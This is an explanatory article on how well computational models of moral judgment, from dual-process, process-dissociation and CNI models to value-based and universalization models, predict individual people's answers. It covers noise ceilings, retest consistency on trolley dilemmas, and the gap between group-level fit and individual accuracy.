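# How well computational models of moral judgment predict individual people's answers

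## What it means to predict one person's moral judgment

A computational model of moral judgment is an equation or computer program that takes a description of a situation and returns a moral verdict, such as whether an act is wrong, how wrong it is, or which of two people to save. Psychologists build these models to test theories of how people reach their verdicts. Computer scientists want them for value learning, which means inferring what people value from their choices or judgments so that an AI system can act on those values. Researchers in both fields often test a model against a group's average answer, but fewer test how well it predicts one person's answers.

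Group-level fit is how closely a model's predictions match the average of many people's answers to each question. Individual-level accuracy is how often, or how closely, the model predicts one person's answers to questions that were not used to fit it. A model can have an almost perfect group-level fit and still predict each person's answers poorly, for mostly arithmetical reasons that apply to any kind of moral question.

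### The task and the models

In a typical experiment, a person reads a series of short cases and responds to each with a yes or no ("Was this acceptable?"), a choice between two options, or a rating on a scale. The researcher fits a model to some of these answers and uses it to predict the rest, which are called held-out answers. Holding answers back matters because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce any answers it is fitted to, including the person's mistakes. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), participants chose which patient should receive an available kidney. A separate model for each participant learned from 70% of that person's choices and predicted the other 30%. The accuracy figures cover 20 repetitions of this procedure.

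Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, distinguish moral decisions, which are about what to do oneself, from moral judgments, which are about whether an action was right. They describe hypocrisy as a disconnect between the two. A model that predicts which acts a person condemns may therefore fail to predict what that person does.

There are several competing kinds of model for this task. Models based on dual-process theory treat a moral judgment as the product of a fast emotional response and a slower weighing of outcomes. In rule-based models, the judgment depends on whether the act breaks a rule, whatever its results. In contractualist models, it depends on whether the people affected would agree to the act. Weighted-feature models assign a number to each feature of a case, such as the lives at stake or the ages of the people involved, and add the numbers. Other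 models learn from large collections of written situations and people's verdicts on them. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes one of these, Delphi, a 2021 system for predicting ethical judgments of everyday scenarios, along with two text collections for the same kind of work, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories.

### From a weighing to a choice

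Many of these models begin by computing a utility for each option, a single number that stands for how good the option is in the person's eyes. People do not always pick the option with the higher utility, least of all when the two are close, so the model also needs a rule that turns the difference into a probability. The usual one is the logistic choice rule:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

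P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, and U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the two options. For example, an invented person might assign a utility of 0.5 to each life saved. If A saves five people and B saves one, the utilities are 2.5 and 0.5, so the difference is 2 and the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. If A saves only two people, the difference falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%.

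Many versions multiply the utility difference by a number called the steepness, and a larger steepness makes choices more predictable. Yu and colleagues describe such a rule for a task in which participants trade money for themselves against electric shocks to themselves or another person. Two people can give everything the same relative importance but differ in steepness, because one chooses the option with the higher utility almost every time and the other does so less consistently. In a version without a separate steepness, the overall size of the weights plays the same role, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling the steepness.

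### Accuracy, correlation and the baselines

For yes-or-no answers and choices, the obvious score is accuracy, the percentage of held-out answers that the model gets right. Accuracy means little without a comparison to a very simple rule. If 75% of people choose A in some case, always guessing A scores 75% without using any information about the individual. If one person answers "wrong" in 75% of cases, always guessing "wrong" scores 75% for that person without using any information about the cases. Researchers call such a rule a majority baseline. A model meant to capture how one person judges has to beat both baselines, and an accuracy of 78% could be a large improvement or almost none, depending on how high they are.

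Accuracy also does not measure a model's confidence. A model that gave the person's actual choice a probability of 51% gets the same score as one that gave it 99%.

For ratings, researchers mostly report the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which runs from −1 to 1, or R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the predictions account for. Correlation measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the ratings, so a model whose every prediction is two points too high still correlates perfectly with them. That two-point error does lower R² when it is computed directly from the size of the errors. On held-out answers, this R² falls below zero when the model does worse than predicting the same average rating for every case. Some studies instead report the square of the correlation as R², which misses the same errors as the correlation.

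### The noise ceiling

A person may call an act acceptable and then call the same act wrong two weeks later. No model can predict such changes if they follow no pattern, so they limit how well any model can score. The best possible score given this inconsistency is called the noise ceiling.

For a yes-or-no question the derivation is short. Suppose that a person, asked the same question many times over, would give their usual answer with probability s, where s is at least one half. The best possible prediction is the usual answer, and it will be right with probability s. Nobody can read s off a single answer, but asking twice reveals it. The two sittings agree if the person gives the usual answer both times, which has probability s², or the unusual answer both times, which has probability (1 − s)². The agreement rate a is therefore

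a = s² + (1 − s)²

and solving for s gives s = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. If a person's answers agree 82% of the time, s is 0.9, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The ceiling is 90%, well above the retest consistency of 82%. Two noisy answers disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the person's settled view.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, reach the same result by starting from people's errors. They study choices between gambles and write e for the chance that a person's answer differs from their true preference. A person who faces the same choice twice then gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). In their worked example, 32% of repeated choices reverse, which gives an error rate of 20%. A model that always predicted the true preference would then be right 80% of the time.

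For ratings, the corresponding step uses the retest correlation r, the correlation between a person's ratings on two occasions. If each rating is a stable part plus noise, r equals the stable part's share of the variance, and a model that predicted the stable part perfectly would correlate with the actual ratings at √r. A retest correlation of 0.64 therefore caps the model's correlation at 0.8 and its R² at 0.64. The √r limit is a standard result of classical test theory, the statistics of imperfect measurement, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses it to set a ceiling for models that predict people's judgments of image authenticity.

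The computed ceiling depends on assumptions that people don't always meet. The noise must be independent from one sitting to the next, as it would be with the lapses of attention, misread descriptions and wrong button presses that *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* lists. The person must also not remember the earlier answer. Someone who recalls it and repeats it to be consistent raises the agreement rate, which makes the computed ceiling too high. In the second of their two studies, Birnbaum and Bahra made remembering harder by putting at least 107 other trials between any two presentations of the same choice, but a vivid story about a runaway trolley would be easier to remember than one of those choices.

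Settled views can also change. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports an experiment in which people chose between the same two snacks twice in one session. They repeated their choice more often when the two presentations came close together, because their preferences had drifted during the session. Drift between two sittings lowers the agreement rate, so the computed ceiling is too low for a model whose training and test answers all come from a single sitting, and such a model can exceed it. Birnbaum and Bahra allow for drift by assuming that true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks. If reversals within a block are only slips, as their theory holds, the two directions of reversal should be about equally common, so a participant with 14 reversals one way and 2 the other in 20 blocks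 does not fit the theory.

The formula also assumes that every question is equally hard for the person, but moral cases vary widely in difficulty. Suppose someone always gives the same answer on 64% of the cases and answers at random, with even odds, on the other 36%. Their two sets of answers would agree on all of the steady cases and about half of the others, or 82% in total, the same rate as before. But the best possible model would now score only 82%, because it can do no better than chance on the random answers. So an agreement rate of 82% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere between 82% and 90%, even if the noise is independent and the person doesn't remember their earlier answers. The ceiling also depends on the set of cases as well as the person, so a researcher can raise it by adding easy cases.

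Some studies estimate a ceiling on prediction accuracy without asking anyone the same question twice. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. Their lower bound on the ceiling was the accuracy of predicting each participant's answers from the majority of the others. This is a sensible benchmark for a pooled model, which has a single set of parameters for everybody, but it doesn't limit a model of one person, which can exceed it where people differ in a stable way.

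Another way to allow for inconsistency is to divide a model's accuracy by the person's own retest consistency, which gives a normalised accuracy. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer survey questions in the role of particular participants, who took the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The model matched 68.85% of the participants' answers and the participants matched 81.25% of their own, giving a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.33. The score can also exceed 1.0. For the person with 82% agreement and a true ceiling of 90%, a perfect model would score 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

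### Why averages flatter a model

Suppose that 30% of the variance in a set of moral ratings is shared, because nearly everyone judges some acts to be worse than others, and that the remaining 70% comes from personal views and noise. A model that captures the shared part perfectly will correlate at 1.0 with the average ratings of a very large group, because personal views and noise cancel out in the average. It will correlate at √0.3, or about 0.55, with a single person's ratings.

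The two figures differ only because one uses averaged ratings. The same model would correlate at 0.90 with the mean rating of just ten people, and at 0.99 with the mean of a hundred. A high correlation with group averages is therefore compatible with almost any level of accuracy in predicting individuals' ratings.

The effect can be severe in real data. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) examines how long people take to decide content moderation dilemmas. Together, the post attributes that the researchers varied explain 6.6% of the variance in response times for single decisions, so a predictor that captured all their effects would correlate with those times at only about 0.26. The same arithmetic applies to predicting verdicts.

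*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) estimates how much of people's deviation from the average answer to each question a better model could predict. It uses a survey whose participants answered the same questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable and 39% was noise. Nearly nine tenths of the stable part was specific to how a given person answered a given question, and very little came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The survey was mostly not about morality, and moral cases may behave differently. But if the same split held for the invented ratings above, a model that predicted only the average answer would reach a correlation of 0.55, while one that also predicted each person's stable deviations perfectly could reach about 0.85.

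Ahn and colleagues also propose comparing any model of a person with a baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question. They reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models as stand-ins for people. Six of them compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, but none of the six reported this baseline. When Ahn and colleagues applied it, the baseline scored higher than the language models in all four of their datasets.

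*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) goes further and measures success only where the average is of little use. One measure is the correlation on the one-third of items that people disagree about most. The other is how often the model predicts which of two items a given person rates higher, when the two are almost tied in the population average. A model that predicts only the average gets about half of these pairs right by construction, so any accuracy above half must come from knowledge of the person.

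### Four sources of error

A model can miss a held-out answer for several reasons, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. The person may have been inconsistent. The model may have the wrong form, as when a researcher fits a sum of good and bad consequences to somebody who refuses to break promises. The model's description of the case may leave out something that mattered to the person. Or the person may have given too few answers to estimate the model's parameters well. Inconsistency has no remedy, and the other three problems each need a different one.

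Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, designed a measure that separates a wrong form from the rest. They start from the observation that an accuracy of 55% would be a triumph in predicting the movement of a stock price and a disgrace in predicting the movement of the Earth. What counts is how much of the achievable improvement a model delivers:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

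Fudenberg and colleagues' clearest example comes from economics. In an earlier experiment, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts each lottery's expected value and has a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model in which people distort probabilities, reduces the error to 67.38. To estimate the lowest achievable error, they built a lookup table that predicts each lottery's average answer in the training data, and its error was 65.58. Although prospect theory's error still looks large, the theory achieved 36.43 points of a possible 38.23-point reduction, a completeness of 95%.

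The measure also applies to moral answers. For example, a hypothetical person might judge 75% of cases morally wrong and give the same answer on retest 82% of the time, with a ceiling of 90% on how accurately their answers can be predicted.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wrong" | 75% | 0.91 | 0% |
| A fitted model | 84% | 1.02 | 60% |
| The person's usual answer to each case | 90% | 1.10 | 100% |

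A rule that uses no information about the case has a normalised accuracy of 0.91 here, but a completeness of zero. Completeness also shows that the fitted model misses two fifths of the possible improvement over that rule, even though the model appears to exceed the person's own consistency.

The lowest achievable error depends on what information is available. In the lottery example, the lookup table contained the prizes and probabilities but nothing about the student, so its remaining error came from both each student's inconsistency and the differences between students. Fudenberg and colleagues then sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and gave each group its own table, and the error fell to 55.45. The comparison is rough because the test set was smaller, but knowing a little about who was answering reduced the error by about ten points, while perfecting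 the theory for the average student could have reduced it by fewer than two. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that several papers have found economic models nearly complete, but where those findings come from pooled answers, they describe how well the models fit the group.

Comparing a lookup table with a retest ceiling can show whether a model is missing information about the case. The retest ceiling reflects everything the person read, while the table reflects only the features the researcher recorded. If one person's table falls well short of their retest ceiling, and there are enough answers to fill the table, then something in the case that the model wasn't given influenced the person. This is a small concern when a computer assembles the cases from a fixed list of features, but a large one when the cases are written stories.

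A theory can also achieve high completeness merely because it is flexible, as Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Einsiedler (2026) examined this problem with the same lottery data in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. She took each theory's parameters from earlier literature rather than fitting them to the students' answers. On the lotteries over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness. A rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from fitting. She also treated each theory as describing a population whose members have different parameters, and found that disappointment aversion and expected utility theory could not produce as much variation as the students showed. This second test is directly relevant to moral models, which can predict the average answer correctly while implying that people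 are more alike than they are.

Having too few answers is the most common of the four problems and, when predicting individuals, often the most serious. One way to detect it is to refit the model on growing portions of the data and watch the error. When Fudenberg and colleagues gave their lottery table a tenth of the answers, its error was 69.47. With half of them it was 65.68, and adding the other half barely reduced it further. That experiment had nearly 9,000 answers about 50 lotteries. A single participant in a moral experiment may give only a few dozen, about cases that differ in many ways at once. A lookup table would then be unusable because most of its rows would be empty, and estimates of even a small set of weights may be very unreliable. A pooled model avoids the shortage by using everybody's answers, but it predicts the same thing for everybody. A hierarchical model compromises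 by giving each person separate parameters but using the group to help estimate them. Somebody with ten answers gets weights close to the typical ones, while somebody with several hundred gets weights based largely on their own answers.

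## Sacrificial dilemmas and dual-process theory

Psychologists studying moral judgment have used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others, more than any other kind of story. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Either act would kill one person to save five, but people accept diverting the trolley far more often than pushing the man.

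The best-known explanation of the difference is dual-process theory, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues began to set out in 2001. According to the theory, a fast emotional response favours refusing the sacrifice, while a slower weighing of outcomes favours accepting it. Psychologists call a refusal "deontological", after the philosophical view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and an acceptance "utilitarian", after the view that the best act is the one with the best results overall. Greene later proposed that the emotional response is triggered by personal force, in which the agent's own muscles deliver the harm, as in pushing a man but not in diverting a trolley.

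The theory predicts that people will accept the sacrifice less often when something hampers their reasoning, such as time pressure or a second task that occupies memory. It also predicts that people who reason better, or who feel less aversion to harm, will accept it more often. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) cites twelve papers in which hampering or encouraging reasoning had the predicted effect and ten in which it did not. The evidence on differences between people is somewhat better, with eight papers linking measures of reasoning to utilitarian answers, three finding no link and two giving mixed results.

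Response times can also be explained in more than one way. People who favour pushing the man usually take longer to answer than people who oppose it, which fits the idea that they have to override a first reaction. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012) offers an alternative that does not require one process to come before the other. A Rasch model gives each person a number for their readiness to accept sacrifices, and each dilemma a number for how hard its sacrifice is to accept. The probability of acceptance is a logistic function of the difference between the two numbers. If people are slowest when the numbers are close, those who accept a sacrifice that most people reject will be slow to answer, as will those who refuse one that most people accept.

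In *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, Cohen and Quinlan (2025) object that dual-process theory predicts only the direction of an effect, not its size. They add that researchers often infer from a shift in answers that the emotional process was active, which assumes the theory instead of testing it. The objection matters even more for predicting individuals, because knowing that time pressure lowers acceptance is not enough to predict whether a particular person will push the man. Two measurement models do assign numbers to each person's tendencies.

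### Process dissociation

Someone who accepts the sacrifice in an ordinary dilemma may give great weight to the five lives or may not mind harming the one, and their answer doesn't show which. Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced to this field in 2013, separates these explanations by adding dilemmas in which both utilitarian and deontological principles forbid the act. An invented example is pushing the man off the bridge to spare five people a few bruises.

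The model has two parameters. U is the probability that weighing outcomes decides the person's answer. D is the probability that aversion to harm decides it, given that outcomes have not. If neither decides it, the person accepts the act. This gives

P(reject | both principles forbid) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject | principles conflict) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the second rejection rate by 1 − U gives D. Suppose a person rejects 90% of the acts that both principles forbid and 50% of those on which the principles conflict. U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and D is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If another person's rates are 60% and 50%, U is 0.1 and D is about 0.56. Both tendencies are weaker in the second person, although the two people reject acts at the same rate in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas.

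Patil and colleagues used this method in several of their eight studies, which had 4,204 participants in all. Better reasoners leaned more towards utilitarian answers but were no less averse to harm. This supports dual-process theory over the rival explanation that better reasoners accept sacrifices because harm upsets them less.

Estimates for a single person are much less precise than averages over thousands of people. If the person with rates of 90% and 50% had answered ten dilemmas of each kind, the standard error of U would be about 0.18, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.04 to 0.76.

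### The CNI model

In both kinds of dilemma that process dissociation uses, rejecting the act means doing nothing. Someone who just prefers not to intervene would therefore seem to have a strong aversion to harm. Gawronski and others designed the CNI model to separate these two tendencies. It has three parameters: C for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms, and I for a general preference for inaction over action (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020, *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*).

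Estimating the model's three parameters takes four versions of each dilemma. In two versions a norm forbids the action, for example because it would kill someone, and in the other two a norm requires it, for example because it would save someone's life. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. In the model, consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they do not, norms decide it with probability N. If neither does, the person stays inactive with probability I. The last column of the table shows an invented person with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6.

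| Norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids action | Exceed costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 47% |
| Forbids action | Below costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 17% |
| Requires action | Exceed costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 75% |
| Requires action | Below costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 45% |

In the model, raising the benefits above the costs adds exactly C to the probability of acting, whichever norm applies. A test of the model's fit can check only whether this increase is the same under both norms, because the three adjustable parameters can otherwise match the four rates.

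Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, rejected the model as a way of studying moral dilemmas. They argued that a bias against action is one reason people give deontological answers, so a model should not treat the two as alternatives. They also doubted that anyone could swap action and inaction without changing how strong the norms are, because people think killing is worse than letting die. In two studies, they asked participants whether a rule favoured one response to a dilemma, and many named rules that conflicted with the researchers' classification.

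Gawronski and colleagues conceded that describing only N as sensitivity to norms was potentially misleading, because a general preference for inaction can follow from the norm "first, do no harm". They did not accept that unequal norms undermine the model, since any asymmetry between killing and letting die would appear in the difference between N and I. On the disagreement about rules, they replied that N measures only how far a person's answers change between the two kinds of norm, not what the person was thinking. They added that Baron and Goodwin's reanalyses, which seemed to show unstable results, had not used the CNI model.

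Baron and Goodwin returned to the point about rules in a rejoinder with the same main title, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. They argued that Gawronski's test of a dilemma requires only that most participants agree with the classification, so a dissenting minority could still change the conclusions. This objection is especially serious for predicting individuals, because someone who sincerely believes that the relevant rule supports the opposite choice would get a low N even if they follow rules closely.

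Research with the CNI model has also produced evidence against dual-process theory, which would predict that reflection increases sensitivity to consequences rather than norms. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made participants more sensitive to norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences.

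### What the parameters can predict

A researcher could estimate a person's U and D, or C, N and I, from some of their answers and use them to predict the rest. None of the process dissociation or CNI studies described here does this. Gawronski and colleagues judge fit by comparing the model's predicted rates with the same rates they used to estimate its parameters, and Patil and colleagues correlate the parameters with measures of reasoning. Both are reasonable ways to test a theory about processes, but neither shows how accurately the models predict an individual's answers.

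Judging from the equations, such a test would probably show little gain. Process dissociation assigns the same probability to every dilemma of a given kind, so its forecast is only as good as guessing the person's more common answer to dilemmas of that kind. For someone who rejects the harmful action in half of the conflict dilemmas, it predicts a 50% chance of rejection in each new one, whether the story involves a stranger on a bridge or a crying baby. The CNI model does almost the same with four kinds of dilemma. Fitting it to three kinds and predicting the fourth would be a harder test. For the invented person in the table, the equality implies an acting rate of 17% + 75% − 47% = 45% in the last row.

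To do better, a model needs some information about what distinguishes one dilemma from another.

### Predicting choices from separately measured values

*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* (Cohen, Quinlan and Liu, 2023) tested a model that treats a sacrificial dilemma like any other choice between two things of different value, with no separate emotional and reasoning processes. The values came from an earlier study in which American students rated people and objects against a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. A student who valued a nun twice as much as the chimpanzee would answer 2,000. The model used the students' answers for each item as that item's distribution of values.

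The model turns these distributions into choices by a random walk. At each step, it draws one value from each option's distribution and moves towards the option with the higher draw, until it reaches one option's boundary and chooses that option. The more the distributions overlap, the longer the walk tends to take and the more often it ends at the less valuable option. Starting the walk nearer to the "do nothing" boundary represents a bias towards inaction.

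In the experiments, participants chose whether to let one person or group die or save them by sacrificing another. The options covered 23 social roles, including soldiers, orphans and thieves. With the American valuations as input, the model accounted for 88% and 91% of the variance in the averaged choices and response times of two British samples, and 93% in a Chinese sample. When Cohen and colleagues fitted it to part of the data and tested it on the rest, the figures were 82%, 89% and 88%. To fit the Chinese data, the model needed a strong bias towards inaction, with the starting point moved 57% of the way to the "do nothing" boundary. Without a bias, it accounted for only 32% of the variance in those data.

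Valuations also predicted choices much better than the number of lives did. In the second British experiment, where groups ranged from one person to 53, the difference in group size explained 34% of the variance in the averaged choices, while a regression that used the valuations explained 87%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that accepting a sacrifice mainly reflects counting lives.

All of these figures measure group-level fit. Before fitting the model, Cohen and colleagues averaged all participants' answers at each level of overlap, and they state that the model cannot predict any individual response. In this pooled model, a nun is worth about the same to everyone, and differences in answers are treated as noise. The researchers also excluded participants who chose the more valuable option no more often than chance, because they considered them inattentive. This rule removed six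 people across the two British experiments and nobody in China. It would also remove an attentive person whose values differed sharply from those of American students.

### How often people repeat their answers

When people answer the same dilemma twice, their second answer resembles their own first answer more than it resembles a stranger's. This would not happen if everyone shared the same values and differed only through noise. Even so, people's answers change considerably between tests.

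*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports the most detailed retest. The researchers asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, about six dilemmas in which one death would save several lives. They asked again six to eight days later, changing the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle.

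| Dilemma | Retest correlation | Changed rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poisonous gas to one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Kill a fellow hostage | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Smother a crying baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
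| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

Ratings that changed moved by 1.93 points on average, and those that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.56, more than half the length of the scale. A further 5% of ratings moved onto the midpoint and 6% moved off it. The transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals but one of the lowest correlations, probably because nearly everyone gave similar answers. When people barely differ, even a little noise can change their rank order. The correlation alone can therefore be a poor measure of how often people contradict themselves.

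By the square-root formula for ratings, a retest correlation of 0.66 limits a model's correlation with people's ratings of a dilemma to about 0.81, and its R² to 0.66. The 14% of reversals imply that people choose the same side of the scale both times in about 86% of cases. The maximum accuracy for predicting which side a person will choose is then about 92% if every answer is equally noisy, or as low as 86% if people are settled on some dilemmas and undecided on others. These two limits are slightly too high because some answers move on or off the midpoint. The maximum also varies between dilemmas, and under the equal-noise assumption it is about 89% for the gas story and 96% for the transplant.

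These inconsistencies would matter less if people had reconsidered the dilemmas and reached better judgments, because a model could then aim to predict the later answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this with a third session another week later, which 241 people completed satisfactorily. Changes made for good reasons should last, but people who had reversed their answer to a dilemma between the first two sessions had almost five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who would change, and two other measures of thinking style were only weakly associated with reversals, in opposite directions. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas, and they accounted for only 19% of the reversals.

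Some of the changes may reflect further thought, since people often misjudge why they changed their minds, but most look like noise. The noise came from many participants, not just a few careless ones. Between the first two sittings, 46% of people reversed no answers, 33% reversed one and 21% reversed two or more, compared with the 40%, 40% and 20% expected if everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each answer. The repeated reversals suggest that most people are close to undecided on a few dilemmas, which would put the ceiling nearer to 86% than 92%.

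Answers were more consistent between the second and third sittings, when the correlation rose to 0.74 and reversals fell to 12%. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) reports that dropouts do not explain the improvement, because the 241 people who stayed had a correlation of 0.67 between the first two sittings. These participants may have settled their views, or they may have begun to remember their answers.

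In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) tested 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart. Participants gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas, and their average answers correlated at 0.66 between the two tests. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their own result as a replication, but their 0.66 is for single dilemmas. Averaging over five dilemmas cancels some of the noise, so single answers in the earlier study were probably less consistent than 0.66 suggests.

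Sacrificial dilemmas are deliberately difficult, but their retest correlations fall in the middle of the range found for other moral questionnaires. Rehren compared them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its developers found retest correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 over about five weeks. Another team found correlations from 0.46 to 0.75 for the same questionnaire over a month, and from 0.66 to 0.87 for its own questionnaire about morality as cooperation.

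In a third dataset, 127 people reversed 10% to 15% of their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire over one year and, depending on the topic, 13% to 20% over two and a half years. These rates are close to those for the dilemmas after a single week. Although the questions were different, the similarity suggests that much of the disagreement between two sittings is noise that is present from the start, and that slow changes in people's views contribute less.

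Consistency also depends on how much a person sees an issue as a moral one. In five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that people's attitudes were more stable when they considered them moral, even after allowing for how certain they were and how important the topic was to them. The size of the effect varied by topic. The highest accuracy a model can reach may therefore differ between two people who answer the same questions.

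Some of the inconsistency may come from the method. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that participants may not take far-fetched stories seriously, and might answer more consistently if real lives were at stake. Whatever its cause, the inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict answers to the stories.

### One leaning or several

The simplest model of a person's stable views would place them on a single line from deontological to utilitarian. *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?* (Laakasuo and Sundvall, 2016) tested this idea on answers to twelve widely used dilemmas, using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities behind many correlated answers. Among 156 people tested in a laboratory in Helsinki, one factor accounted for the answers reasonably well, and two further studies supported the same structure. Answers to three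 dilemmas about sacrificing children had something in common beyond this factor.

A single factor can arise from more than one process. Each of the twelve dilemmas sets the benefits of an act against the harm it does. In process dissociation, a person's answers to such dilemmas depend on the utilitarian tendency U and the deontological tendency D only through the single number (1 − U)D. People could therefore vary independently in both tendencies, and their answers would still appear to vary along one dimension.

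Other methods do find more than one dimension. In Patil and colleagues' study, participants' utilitarian leaning varied with their reasoning ability, but their aversion to harm did not. *Sensitivity to Moral Principles Predicts Both Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* pools five studies with 1,218 participants to examine how much more strongly people object to harm that is active, direct or intended than to harm that is passive, indirect or a side effect. People who were more sensitive to these distinctions had stronger deontological and utilitarian tendencies, which would be impossible if one tendency were just the opposite of the other. *Contrasting Two Models of Utilitarian Reasoning* (2023) further distinguishes willingness to harm someone for the greater good from willingness to help everyone impartially. Sacrificial dilemmas measure only the willingness to harm.

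Even on sacrificial dilemmas, a single score per person misses much of the predictable variation in people's answers. The single factor in the Helsinki study accounted for 25% of the differences between people on the footbridge dilemma and 62% on the dilemma it fitted best, with an average of about 42% over all twelve. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest suggests that about 66% of such differences are stable over a week. If the 42% and 66% applied to the same dilemmas, the predictions of a model given each person's exact general leaning would correlate at about 0.64 with their ratings, against a ceiling of 0.81. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different stories and wording, and the 42% may partly reflect people's moods on the day. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people hold stable views about particular kinds of sacrifice, such as killing a child, that their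 general leaning does not reveal.

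## When breaking a rule is acceptable: rule-based and contractualist models

In a sacrificial dilemma, a rule against harming someone conflicts with a good outcome. Before breaking a more ordinary rule, a person can also consider whether the people affected would agree to an exception. For example, an employee who hands in a weekly report late because she spent the day helping her supervisor through a crisis can reasonably assume the supervisor won't mind. In contractualist models, this kind of agreement, which is usually imagined rather than real, determines whether an act is acceptable.

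To test these models, researchers need stories for which the models predict different answers. If people's verdicts change with what others want while the rule and the act's actual results stay the same, neither a rule-based nor an outcome-based model can fully explain the verdicts. The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues ran two sets of experiments this way, one about a fishing hook and one about a neighbour's property. In both, a contractualist model explained changes in the group's average answer, but most participants gave the same answer to every case they saw.

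### The fishing hook

People often object to an act by asking, "What if everybody did that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) built a model of this reasoning, which they call universalization. Someone who universalizes judges an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which is different from everyone actually doing it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but letting everyone feel free to become one does no harm, because few people want to.

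Universalization resembles contractualism because it rules out privileges that a person could not grant to everyone else. It also resembles rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that have the best results. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

In the main story, twenty people are fishing at a lake on holiday when a new hook becomes available that catches many more fish. The fish population will be unharmed if fewer than three people use the hook, but it will die out if more than seven do. One of them, John, wants to use the hook. He asks the others and learns that none of them will, so he would do no damage by using it. In the low-interest version, the others don't want to use the hook. In the high-interest version, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. Participants said whether it would be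 acceptable for John to use the hook.

The model gives the probability of a yes as

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

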